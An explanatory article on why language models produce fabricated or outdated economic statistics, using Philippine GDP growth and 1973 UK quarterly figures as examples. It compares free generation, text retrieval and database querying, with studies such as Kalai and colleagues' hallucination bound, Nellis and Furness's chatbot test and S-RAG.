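# Grounding numerical claims in databases to reduce fabricated statistics

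## What a statistic is and the three ways a model can produce one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer many questions with numbers, some of which are wrong. These mistakes are hard to spot because a wrong growth rate reads like a right one. A *fabricated statistic* is a figure that a model states as fact without support from any source it used, even if the figure is close to the truth. *Grounding* a numerical claim means tying it to a source outside the model. For statistics, that source is often a database, since statistical agencies already keep their figures in databases and a program can look up an exact value there.

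Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, gives a hypothetical example in which a model generates a figure of 6 percent for the Philippines' 2024 growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces), when the World Bank's official figure is 5.7 percent. The two numbers alone aren't enough to determine whether the model made a mistake or, if it did, what kind.

### A number and what fixes its meaning

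A number such as 5.7 becomes a statistic only when someone specifies what it measures (the indicator), the place, the period, the unit, and the source and its version. The number and these details together make up a *statistical record*. Changing one detail usually changes the correct number, often to one that is just as believable.

Country and year are the easiest to see. The table in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects East Asia and the Pacific* (2026) lists growth of 5.7 percent for the Philippines in 2024, compared with 5.0 for Indonesia and 7.1 for Viet Nam. The Philippine figure for 2023 is 5.5. The length of the period also matters. When the first figures came out, Mangaluz (2025) reported in *Philippines ends 2024 with 5.6% economic growth, missing gov't target* that the economy grew by 5.2 percent in the last quarter of 2024.

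Unit and indicator take more care. According to Malaya Business Insight's *PH 2024 economy grows 5.6%, below govt target* (2025), Philippine GDP at constant 2018 prices rose from 21.05 trillion pesos in 2023 to 22.23 trillion in 2024. That increase can be reported as 1.18 trillion pesos or as 5.6 percent. It is *real* growth, which values both years' output at 2018 prices to remove the effect of inflation. At current prices, the ones people actually paid, GDP rose from 24.31 trillion to 26.43 trillion pesos, which works out to 8.7 percent. This is *nominal* growth, which includes both extra output and higher prices.

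A person who asks for "economic growth" nearly always wants real growth, but the phrase can also mean nominal growth. FocusEconomics' *Economic Growth in Philippines*, a page from a commercial data provider, lists both in one table, 5.6 and 8.7, in rows that each begin "Economic Growth". The table also gives GDP in US dollars, which rose from 437 billion in 2023 to 462 billion in 2024, an increase of about 5.7 percent. This matches the World Bank's figure for real growth only by coincidence, because the dollar totals reflect prices and the exchange rate as well as output. The table also gives 5.7 for real growth in 2021. Someone who checked only an answer's digits would accept all of these figures.

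The 5.6 and 5.7 percent figures come from different versions of the same statistic. The Philippine Statistics Authority first published 5.6 percent on 30 January 2025. It raised the figure to 5.7 percent on 3 April, as reported in Flores (2025), *Philippines revises Q4 2024 GDP up to 5.3% y/y*. Revisions like this are routine. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *PSA releases annual revisions of the National Accounts of the Philippines* describes an approved revision policy in line with international practice and announces a cut in 2023 growth from 5.6 to 5.5 percent. Interaksyon's *Philippines Q2 GDP revised upwards to 2.4%* (2026) reports a more recent revision, which raised growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 2.3 to 2.4 percent.

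In Malaya Business Insight's *PH raises 2024 GDP growth to 5.7%*, John Paolo Rivera of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies said that the 2024 revision "doesn't drastically change the outlook". But someone checking a number needs that tenth of a point to tell the two records apart. The older record is still correct about what the authority announced in January 2025, which was 5.6%.

Official statisticians have a standard vocabulary for this, called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange). The training unit *Essential SDMX concepts* splits an observation into dimensions, a measure and attributes. The dimensions, such as area and time, together identify the observation, and the measure is its value. Attributes add information, such as whether the value is provisional or an estimate, but don't help identify the observation. So if a dataset marks a value as provisional only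 through an attribute, January's 5.6 and April's 5.7 have the same dimensions.

Attributes are also easy to lose in copying. The World Bank's table lists Philippine growth in 2026 as 5.3 percent, under a column heading marked "f" for forecast. Without the "f", the forecast reads as a recorded figure, which would be doubtful given growth of 2.4 percent in the second quarter.

### Four ways to be wrong

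It helps to keep four faults apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A model may invent the value, which is the plain form of fabrication. For example, it might write that the Philippine economy grew by 6.3 percent in 2024 when no source it used contains that number for anything relevant. A correct guess of 5.7 percent would also count as fabricated, because no source the model used supports it.

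Or the value may be real but belong to a different record, such as Viet Nam's 7.1 or the nominal 8.7. This error is harder to catch than an invented number, because a reader who looks for the number will find it in a respectable source and may not check further.

An outdated value was once correct but no longer is. The Philippine Department of Finance's *PH economy maintained steady growth in 2024 despite challenges* gives growth as 5.6 percent, the first-release figure that the statistics authority later raised to 5.7. A model could copy that page accurately and still give its user an outdated figure.

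Finally, a model can make a calculation error even when every input is right. Growth is the increase divided by the *earlier* year's total. Dividing the 1.18 trillion peso increase by the later year's 22.23 trillion gives 5.3 percent, which is wrong but plausible. That figure appears in no source, but unlike an invented value it was calculated from real inputs, so anyone who has the inputs and the working can find the mistake.

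The 6 percent in Solatorio's example could be an invention. It could be 5.7 rounded to the nearest whole number, which some uses would allow. It could also be a real value from the wrong record, because the government's growth target for 2024 was 6 to 6.5 percent. The user reads the same sentence in every case, and can't tell which it is without knowing how the model produced the number.

### Models, tables and queries

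A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, and adds one of the likely ones to its answer. Digits are tokens too, so a model working on its own produces "5.7" by the same process as "percent".

A *structured store* works quite differently. It is a database, table or statistical service that holds its values under defined fields, so that a program can ask for one of them exactly. Here is a table with three rows, using the World Bank's figures from January 2026:

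| country | indicator | year | value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHL | real_gdp_growth | 2023 | 5.5 |
| PHL | real_gdp_growth | 2024 | 5.7 |
| VNM | real_gdp_growth | 2024 | 7.1 |

Each row is one observation and each column is one field. The *schema* describes the database's tables, their columns and how the tables link to one another. Some of a record's meaning may be only in the schema. For example, these rows don't show that the values are percentages, so the unit has to be in the schema or its notes.

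A *key* is a column, or combination of columns, that identifies exactly one row. In this table the key is country, indicator and year together, since "PHL" alone matches two rows and so does "2024". SDMX datasets follow the same principle. On the reference page *Dimension*, the values are joined into a single label, so A.UK.H1B2.2002 identifies one annual British observation. The table above has no version column, so if the second row once held the January figure of 5.6, the revision overwrote it and a query can no longer retrieve it.

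SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of tables. A query for the Philippine figure looks like this:

```sql
SELECT value
FROM growth
WHERE country = 'PHL'
  AND indicator = 'real_gdp_growth'
  AND year = 2024;
```

The query selects the value column from the "growth" table for rows that meet all three conditions. Only one row does, and the database returns 5.7. If the last line had 2023 instead, the database would return 5.5 even if the user meant a different year, because it can't detect which year the user meant.

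Most databases spread their contents over several tables, and a *join* combines tables by matching values in a shared column. A second table might list each country code beside the country's name and region. Joining it to the growth table on the code lets a user ask about "Philippines" instead of "PHL", or about every country in a region at once. Names in real databases are harder to read than the ones in this example. The World Bank labels its series for annual GDP growth WB_WDI_NY_GDP_MKTP_KD_ZG, and a person or program has to translate the user's words into that string. Translating an ordinary question into a SQL query is called *text-to-SQL*.

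### Three paths from question to number

A model can produce a figure for Philippine growth in three ways, which differ most in the step at which the digits are chosen.

In *free generation* the model answers from what it learned in training, without consulting any source. It generates the digits along with the rest of the sentence instead of copying them from a record. If the training text repeated the right figure often enough, the most likely digits may well be correct. But reports from early 2025 have 5.6 and later ones have 5.7, and a model trained on both has no version field to keep them apart. All four faults can happen in free generation, and a reader can't tell them apart from the output alone.

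In *text retrieval*, which engineers usually call retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages or documents and passes them to the model along with the question, and the model answers from them. Because the numbers are already written in the retrieved text, the model has much less need to invent them, but it still chooses which one to use as it reads the text and writes its answer.

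The model may have to choose among several figures. Malaya Business Insight's report on the first release is only a few hundred words long, but it gives 5.6 percent for the whole economy, 5.6 for industry alone, 5.5 for the previous year and 5.2 for the final quarter, as well as the target the government missed. The answer depends as much on what the search finds as on how the model reads it. If the search finds the Department of Finance's page, the model will probably answer 5.6; if it finds news of the revision, the model will probably answer 5.7. A table on a web page also counts as text in this sense, as long as the model finds the cell by reading rather than by running a query.

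When a model uses a structured store, it writes a query instead of a number. The database runs the query and supplies the digits, so the model chooses only which record to request. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A language model turns the user's request into a structured query, sends it to the programming interface of an official statistical agency, and gets back the figure that the agency published. The database can also do arithmetic in place of the model, since a query can divide one year's total by another's.

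The paper promises the exact published figure "every time", but that figure is useful only if the query selects the right record and the record is current. The exact nominal growth rate is a wrong answer to a question about real growth, and a database that nobody has updated will return last year's version of a figure. A database removes the need to guess what a record contains, but it doesn't settle which record the user meant, which can be hard to determine. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of IMF slides, shows a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 countries surrounded by twenty possible sources, from the OECD to national statistics offices. The next slide surrounds the request with possible indicators, including gross domestic product and gross domestic income.

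The last step, after the database returns a value, is to put that value into a sentence. If a language model does this, it writes the digits out again and may change them. Solatorio treats this as a separate problem and proposes that software compare each displayed number with the retrieved record before marking it as verified.

How a model produces a statistic determines what a reader can check afterwards. *Provenance* is the recorded origin of a number: its source and version, the rows it came from, and the query or calculation that produced it. For the figure in the example table, the provenance would include the World Bank's January 2026 table, the row for the Philippines and the column for 2024. Free generation records no provenance. A model can add a reference, but it generates the reference the same way it generated the number. Text retrieval provides a passage that a reader can compare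 with the answer. A query gives the reader the most to check, because anyone with access can run it again and will get the same answer if the store has kept the same version of the data.

Whether readers use provenance well is a separate question. *Calibrated trust* means accepting right answers and doubting wrong ones. A source label that made readers believe every number a little more would raise trust without calibrating it, so a fair test has to measure readers' reactions to right and wrong answers separately.

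## Numbers produced from the model's memory

If someone asks a language model without access to a source how fast the British economy grew in the first quarter of 1973, it will give a plausible figure, something like 0.5 percent. That answer is badly wrong, because the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, gives 4.9 percent.

A language model learns what kind of number fits a sentence much better than it learns the correct number. Training exposes it to thousands of sentences about quarterly growth, and nearly all of them contain a small percentage with one decimal place. The figure for a particular quarter of 1973 may appear in only a handful of documents or in none. When the model has to write that figure, it spreads probability over dozens of plausible values, barely favouring any of them, and writes one.

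### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn this intuition into a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

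A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, meaning that no rule connects it to anything else, so a model can't work it out from any number of other birthdays. Models rarely misspell words, even when they get dates wrong, because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

Kalai and colleagues relate writing to an easier task, which is sorting a set of statements that are half true and half random errors. Any language model can be used for sorting because it assigns each statement a probability, and a person can label every statement above some threshold as valid. They prove that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts, less some small corrections. A model that can't tell real birthdays from invented ones will therefore write some that are false.

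They then apply this to arbitrary facts. Suppose the training data consist of *N* examples, each a question followed by either its one correct answer or "I don't know". A *singleton* is a question that the training data answer exactly once. The *singleton rate*, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the following holds:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

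Here *err* is the model's error rate on questions drawn from the same mix as the training data. *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays that is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third term accounts for chance and shrinks as the training data grow. At a billion examples, it is also about half a percentage point.

The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model produces any of the answers it gives a probability above 1/*E* and how often the training data contain one of those answers. *Pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, tends to keep this difference small. If the difference were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the data better, and training would already have made that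 change.

If 200 million of a billion examples were singletons, the singleton rate would be 20 percent and the bound would be about 19 percent minus *δ*. In the paper's rounded version, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once.

The model may have memorised some of the facts it saw only once, so it won't necessarily get them wrong. Singletons are used to estimate how much the model never saw. This follows an idea from Alan Turing that the share of singletons in a sample approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a fifth of the training examples are singletons, the training data won't contain the answers to roughly a fifth of future questions. For those questions, a model can only guess a date or decline to answer. If it always declined, it would output "I don't know" far more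 often than the phrase appears in its training text, and *δ* would be large. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

Many cells in statistical tables are facts of this kind. A table that covers 200 countries, 50 indicators and 30 years has 300,000 cells, and journalists write about very few of them. Many news stories report the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, but its growth in a given quarter of the 1990s may appear only in a single file, or in a database that was never part of the training text.

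Growth rates don't fit the theorem exactly, though. They fall within a narrow range, and last year's figure helps predict this year's, so a model can often get close to a value it never saw, though this doesn't help it get the last digit right. The theorem also assumes error-free training data, but real text mixes revised figures with outdated ones. Kalai and colleagues expect flawed data to push error rates above their bound.

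The theorem also does not make false figures inevitable. It applies to models that have only been through pretraining, and the paper describes an easily built system that would not hallucinate. The system would answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know".

### Why models guess instead of declining

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to decline when it has little information, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess that growth was 5.7 percent has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores zero. Guessing scores higher whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a developer who wants a high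 score ends up with a model that always guesses.

The paper examined ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with made-up information.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing tests. With a threshold of 90 percent, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. Guessing would then raise the expected score only if the chance of being right were above 90 percent. Their argument about incentives shows that guessing is the best strategy under the present rules, but not how much of any particular model's guessing those rules cause.

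Models very rarely declined to answer in at least one test that counted refusals. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, turned 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, into questions for two models, which received no documents to work from. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 80.9 percent of the English questions about quantities, meaning measurements, correctly and 16.5 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6 percent. So when it didn't give the right number, it gave a wrong one about 86 percent of the time.

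Answers about dates were worse, with 34.2 percent wrong. Across all kinds of fact, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 22.4 percent in English to 44.1 percent in the least-documented group of languages, which is the direction the singleton argument predicts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates don't show how often current models guess. The questions were also fairly easy compared with those about many other statistics, because measurements in Wikidata often appear in Wikipedia too, and values such as a mountain's height aren't updated every quarter.

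### Tests with economic statistics

Before proposing to have models write database queries, Tebrake and colleagues at the IMF tested how an ordinary chatbot handles a request for official figures. In a prompt quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, they requested a table of economic growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, in a format that a spreadsheet can open. They entered the prompt 25 times: ten times in a single conversation, once in each of ten separate conversations, and five times in a conversation into which they had loaded that issue.

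ChatGPT answered correctly 34 percent of the time in the single conversation, 17 percent in the separate conversations and 14 percent with the document loaded.

The blog doesn't specify the version of ChatGPT, whether it could search the web, or what counted as correct. Scores of 34, 17 and 14 percent suggest that the researchers graded something smaller than whole tables, most likely individual cells. Passing or failing each table would have produced only multiples of 10 percent for ten tables, or multiples of 20 for five. A table of seven countries and eight years has 56 cells. If the researchers did grade cells, a typical answer mixed right and wrong figures, which is arguably worse for the user than a table that is wrong throughout, because a spot check may land on a correct cell.

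If ChatGPT searched the web for the figures, some of the errors came from what it found and read, so the 17 percent doesn't measure errors from memory alone.

The higher score in the single conversation is probably weak evidence of accuracy. The model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so the later tables may largely copy the first. If so, the ten tables are closer to one attempt than to ten, and a first table that happened to be accurate could raise the whole score. The result from separate conversations better indicates what a new user would get.

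The result with the document loaded is the most surprising, because the model had the source in its input. Five answers from one conversation are too few to show that the document made the result worse than 17 percent, but they do show that supplying it did not solve the problem. The model still had to find the right cells in a long report, and nothing prevented it from writing growth rates from memory instead.

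In June 2025, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness ran a smaller test that makes the effect of memory easier to isolate. They asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the UK's percentage change in GDP in each quarter of 1973 (Market Research Society, *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data*, 2025). They chose a year before the web existed because they assumed only a few specialised sites would have the figures. Most of the tools could search the web, but Nellis and Furness ran Meta's Llama model offline, so its answers came from memory alone.

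| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS figures | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama offline, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama offline, second run | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
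| Llama offline, third run | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama offline, fourth run | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.8 |

None of Llama's 16 figures is correct. Its largest errors are for the first quarter of 1973, when growth was exceptionally high. The ONS figure is 4.9 percent, while Llama's answers range from −1.5 to 0.5. A model that has learned typical quarterly growth rates, but not the rate for that quarter, will tend to give an ordinary figure for an unusual quarter. People often ask about a quarter because it was unusual.

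The search tools made errors for a different reason. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis blamed the errors mainly on search programs picking old web pages with outdated figures. The ONS revised its figures for the first two quarters of 1973 sometime between 2018 and 2025, and the earlier figures are still online. ChatGPT's answer matches the ONS figures for the last two quarters and differs by a tenth of a point for the first two, so it may be an accurate copy of an older version.

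Nellis and Furness asked one question a few times, which is enough to show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The tools were also changing from day to day. When Nellis and Furness tried again in September, Google's chatbot and its search summary gave matching answers, unlike in the original test.

### When more financial training makes it worse

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found that training Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on more financial text made it much worse at handling financial figures, even though such training is a natural remedy for that weakness. They trained one copy of the model on about 1,000 examples of professional financial writing, and a second copy on those examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 exercises in working with numbers. The original model and both trained copies then summarised 240 financial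 texts, a third of them excerpts from real company reports.

The original model put an invented sum of money into 5.4 percent of its summaries. The rate was 82.5 percent after training on financial writing and 90.8 percent with the number exercises added, according to the paper's results, though its abstract gives the latter figure as 98 percent. The gap between the original and retrained models was widest for texts that contained no absolute amounts, whose summaries should contain none either. For these texts, the original model invented a sum in 0.8 percent of cases and the retrained versions did so in at least 90 percent.

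Since the second copy also received more training, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate was 64.6 percent, so the number exercises seem to be the cause, rather than the amount of training. The comparison is imperfect because this version often got stuck repeating one sentence and so had fewer chances to invent anything.

Financial summaries usually contain sums of money, and the retrained models learned to include them, again without having the facts they needed. The number exercises taught calculation, but nothing in the training data taught the models when to leave a number out. Li and Liu treat these as separate abilities, and in their experiment the models got worse at leaving numbers out during training meant to improve their calculation.

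The result may not carry over to large commercial models, which are trained far more extensively than this small model, which was lightly retrained on partly artificial data. The task was also summarising, so the model always had a source text. But the invented sums weren't in that text, which makes them a failure of memory. The version trained most on financial language and numbers also invented the most, so a professional style is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

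### Why these errors are hard to spot

Readers usually catch a false number because it is absurdly large or small, has the wrong unit, or contradicts something nearby. A false number that a model produces from a well-learned pattern tends to have none of these faults.

A slide by Tebrake shows how plausible a false figure can be. A chatbot gave a government debt figure of 117.1, while the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts certain government assets. Because the false figure lies between the two real ones, a reader who knew roughly how large the country's debt was would have no reason to question it, and a reader who remembered that there are two measures might assume it was one of them.

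A number's format is no better as a warning that it is wrong. Among the wrong answers that Shen and colleagues sorted by type, 24 percent gave an incorrect value in the correct unit. Many others were real facts that answered a different question, such as a person's date of death given as their date of birth. Only 14 percent were fabrications with no clear source of confusion. In the 1973 test, an offline version of the DeepSeek model answered 4, 3, 5 and −2 percent, which might look suspiciously round to a reader, but Llama's figures had a decimal place, as real ones do.

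Short answers rarely contradict themselves because they contain little that could conflict. Llama's first set of quarterly figures implies that the British economy didn't grow over the year, while the ONS figures compound to growth of about 3.7 percent. Both sets are coherent, so only an outside source can show which is right. An answer that gives both a total and its parts is easier to test, since the parts may not add up to the total, but most people ask for and get only one number.

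Chatbots display general warnings that they can make mistakes. Tebrake fears that people will ignore these warnings because the results look plausible. Because the same warning appears under every answer, it also can't help a reader distinguish the 4.9 from the 0.5.

### Asking the same question again

A simple check might be to ask a model the same question several times, because a model that is guessing may give a different number each time. Llama did this with growth rates across its four runs, and DeepSeek did it with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues note that other researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations.

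Repeating a question exposes a guess when the model spreads its probability over many values. If it gave 20 growth rates equal probability, three independent attempts would all agree only once in 400 times, so disagreement would expose almost any guess. But if it put 90 percent of the probability on one wrong value, all three attempts would return that value 73 percent of the time. Agreement therefore measures how much probability the model puts on an answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

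SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times the answers kept changing* reports a larger test, in which researchers asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 hypotheses true or false, ten times each. ChatGPT was consistent on about 73 percent of them but correctly identified false statements only 16.4 percent of the time. It usually gave the wrong answer on those statements, so asking again would mostly have produced the same error. Agreement is also far more likely with only two possible answers than with growth rates.

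Figures can become fixed in the same way. In Li and Liu's experiment, the retrained models kept inserting the same amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated texts. The most frequent of these appeared in up to half of a model's outputs. Running such a model again on the same text could easily produce the same invented figure. Comparing summaries of different companies is a better check here, since unrelated firms shouldn't all report the same sum.

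A model can repeat an outdated figure just as consistently. If most of its training text has the first-release figure of 5.6 percent for the Philippines, it may give that figure every time. A model that misreads "growth" in a question as nominal growth can also return the nominal rate on every attempt.

When a model is asked the same question repeatedly in one conversation, it can copy its previous answer, so agreement between the answers is weak evidence that it isn't guessing. Llama's runs shared a conversation and still disagreed, which is a stronger sign of guessing than disagreement across four separate conversations would have been. Agreement is also weak evidence when the software's settings make the model choose the most likely token at every step, because the answer then hardly changes from run to run, even if its probability was low.

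Disagreement doesn't show which number is right either. Llama's four answers for the first quarter average −0.6 percent, far from the correct 4.9. Copilot's two runs also disagreed, and the second was correct, but a user with only those two answers couldn't have known that. Someone who wants to use the check should open a new conversation for each attempt and treat differing answers as a reason to look the figure up, but matching answers are a much weaker reason to believe it.

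## Numbers taken from retrieved text

Giving a model documents to read works best when a passage states the answer outright. It is much less reliable when the answer depends on a year, unit or version that the passage leaves out, and it often fails when the answer has to be calculated from many documents.

### From documents to an answer

A retrieval system splits its documents in advance into passages, or *chunks*. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) used chunks of 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, in its experiments. An *embedding model* then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and finds the chunks with the closest lists. It passes a fixed number of these chunks, 40 in those experiments, to a language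 model. The language model reads them, picks out or calculates a figure, and writes the answer.

The first errors arise when documents are split into chunks. The World Bank's growth table has years across the top and countries down the side, so a chunk that begins partway down might contain "Philippines 5.5 5.7" without the years. Company accounts often state "in thousands" or "in millions" once, above the table, so a model given only a lower row may apply the wrong unit. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with research papers. If the publication year is in one chunk and the citation count in another, the system can't link them and may count a paper twice or leave it out.

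Summarising the documents before the search doesn't solve this. *T²-RAGBench* (2025), a test built on financial reports that mix text and tables, included methods that do so. They often got fewer numbers right because the summaries had dropped information needed to answer the questions.

Matching by similarity causes a different kind of error. "The economy grew by 5.5 percent in 2023" and "The economy grew by 5.7 percent in 2024" are nearly the same sentence, so the lists of numbers that represent them are nearly the same too. The year determines which one is right, but it has little effect on the similarity score. Koshorek and colleagues note that similarity search also handles conditions such as "before 2020" poorly. In *T²-RAGBench*, basic retrieval methods put the right document among the top three less than 40 percent of the time on average. Annual reports are probably a hard case because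 companies reuse headings and much of the wording every year.

Other collections are easier to search. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) tested retrieval on 4,980 questions about intelligence reports. A keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question, found at least one passage that supported the answer for 93 to 96 percent of questions. The retrieval systems differed mainly in whether they found *all* the supporting passages. One supporting passage is enough to answer a question about a single figure, but not a question that asks for a total.

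Superseded releases are hard to filter out because an old release is just as relevant to the question as the new one. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) measured how much it helps to rank documents by whether they are still valid. The retriever put the required document first 89.6 percent of the time with this step and 48.3 percent without it. The step needs accurate labels, though. A variant that relied on validity and ignored subject labels scored 97.5 percent with clean labels and 55.4 percent with corrupted ones. Many web pages have no such labels. The Philippine Department of Finance page that gives 2024 growth as 5.6 percent has a date, but a program can't tell from the date alone that a revision followed.

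The model can't be relied on to detect that a source has been revised or withdrawn, either. AI systems have no built-in way to do this, according to an OECD article. It cites a 2025 study in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

Models can make mistakes even when they are given the right passage. *GeopoliticalQA* gave models the correct passages and had another model grade their answers. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave flawed answers to 28 percent of factual questions and 38 percent of questions that required a comparison. It is an open model from 2024, so current models may well do better. ChatGPT scored 14 percent in the IMF's test with the source document loaded, which suggests that long tables are harder still.

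At the writing step, the model may answer when it should decline. A similarity search always returns the closest passages, even if none of them contains the answer. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a system using similarity search answered four of the five questions whose answers weren't in the document, though five questions are too few to estimate a rate.

### A total over 500 records

Suppose 500 clinics each publish an annual report and someone asks how many patients they treated in total in 2025. The average clinic treated 1,200, so the right answer is 600,000. No document contains that number, because nobody has added up the figures.

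If each passage covers one clinic, a system that retrieves 20 passages draws on at most 20 of the 500 reports. If those clinics are typical, their patients add up to 24,000. A model that gives this as the total for all 500 is too low by a factor of 25, even though its addition is correct and every number it used is real.

A more careful model might multiply the total by 25 to account for having only 20 reports. That works if the 20 clinics are typical, but a similarity search doesn't choose at random. It may favour large clinics, whose reports discuss patient numbers at length. If the retrieved clinics averaged 1,800 patients, the estimate would be 900,000. A question about the average would get the answer 1,800 instead of 1,200, which looks reasonable. A question about which clinic treated the most patients would probably get the wrong answer, because that clinic has only a 4 percent chance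 of being among the 20 unless the search favours large clinics.

Retrieving more passages helps, but it's hard to find every relevant one. If a total depended on 500 reports and the search found each one 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would find all 500 less than 1 percent of the time (0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066). On average it would miss five, making the total about 1 percent too low. That error may be acceptable in a rough estimate but not in an official count.

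With the same figures in a table, the question becomes a short query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(patients), COUNT(*)
FROM clinic_reports
WHERE year = 2025;
```

The database goes through every matching row, whether there are 500 or 500,000. The second item in the first line counts the rows, so the user can see whether the total covers all 500 clinics.

Koshorek and colleagues give a real example of the same failure. They asked for the average number of goals scored across all 22 men's football World Cups from 1930 to 2022, using a Wikipedia page for each tournament. The correct answer was about 123.6. Text retrieval supplied figures for only 13 tournaments, and the model correctly divided their 1,739 goals by 13 to get 133.8. The nine missing tournaments must have averaged about 109 goals, so the search results were skewed towards high-scoring ones. The average was 8 percent too high, but a total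 based on the same passages would have been 36 percent too low, so missing records are much harder to notice in an average than in a total.

### Retrieval compared with querying

For an early comparison in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024) wrote 80 questions about five databases, on subjects such as California schools and Formula 1. The questions were divided equally between matching, comparison, ranking and aggregation. Each needed something the database didn't hold, either general knowledge, such as which schools are in the Bay Area, or a judgement, such as which comments are the most sarcastic.

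One text-retrieval system turned every database row into a line of text and gave the model the ten rows closest to the question. It answered no questions correctly. When a model reranked the rows first, the system answered one correctly. A system that had the model write an SQL query did only a little better, answering at most 20 percent of any type of question correctly, because SQL alone can't judge whether text is sarcastic.

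Biswal and colleagues proposed *table-augmented generation*, in which the model writes a query, the database runs it, and the model writes an answer from the result. The query can also have the model judge individual rows. This approach answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, but the researchers wrote those queries by hand with expert knowledge of the tables, so the result shows what the approach could achieve if a model could write equally good queries.

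The aggregation questions were graded only by reading the answers. For a question about the races at the Sepang circuit, text retrieval covered some of them, while the hand-written version summarised every race from 1999 to 2017. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used a 2024 model, and its questions were deliberately hard for SQL.

Koshorek and colleagues started with documents rather than a database. Their system, S-RAG, reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes a schema with fields such as a hotel's name, city and guest rating. A model then fills in one row per document. To answer a question, the system translates it into SQL and runs the query on the resulting table. They compared S-RAG with text retrieval, with a commercial OpenAI service that can search files repeatedly, and with filling the model's input with as much of the documents as would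 fit. Another model graded the answers, and the table below gives the percentage it marked correct.

| Method | Hotels | World Cup | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval, 40 chunks | 33.1 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI's file search | 18.4 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| As much text as fits | 47.3 | 44.1 | 4.0 |
| Query, schema proposed by a model | 51.8 | 76.9 | 23.4 |
| Query, schema prepared by the researchers | 89.9 | 85.6 | 72.5 |

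The hotel questions are the best test of retrieval. The researchers generated the 350 hotel pages themselves, so no model could have seen them in training, and OpenAI's o3 got only 4.9 percent of the questions right without documents. On the World Cup questions, o3 scored 71.2 percent without documents, higher than text retrieval scored with them. But the hotel pages also suit S-RAG unusually well, because the researchers produced them from a table. The prepared schema helped too, since it included every field the questions needed. S-RAG also had a disadvantage, because GPT-4o wrote its answers, while the retrieval methods the researchers built for comparison used o3, a stronger reasoning model.

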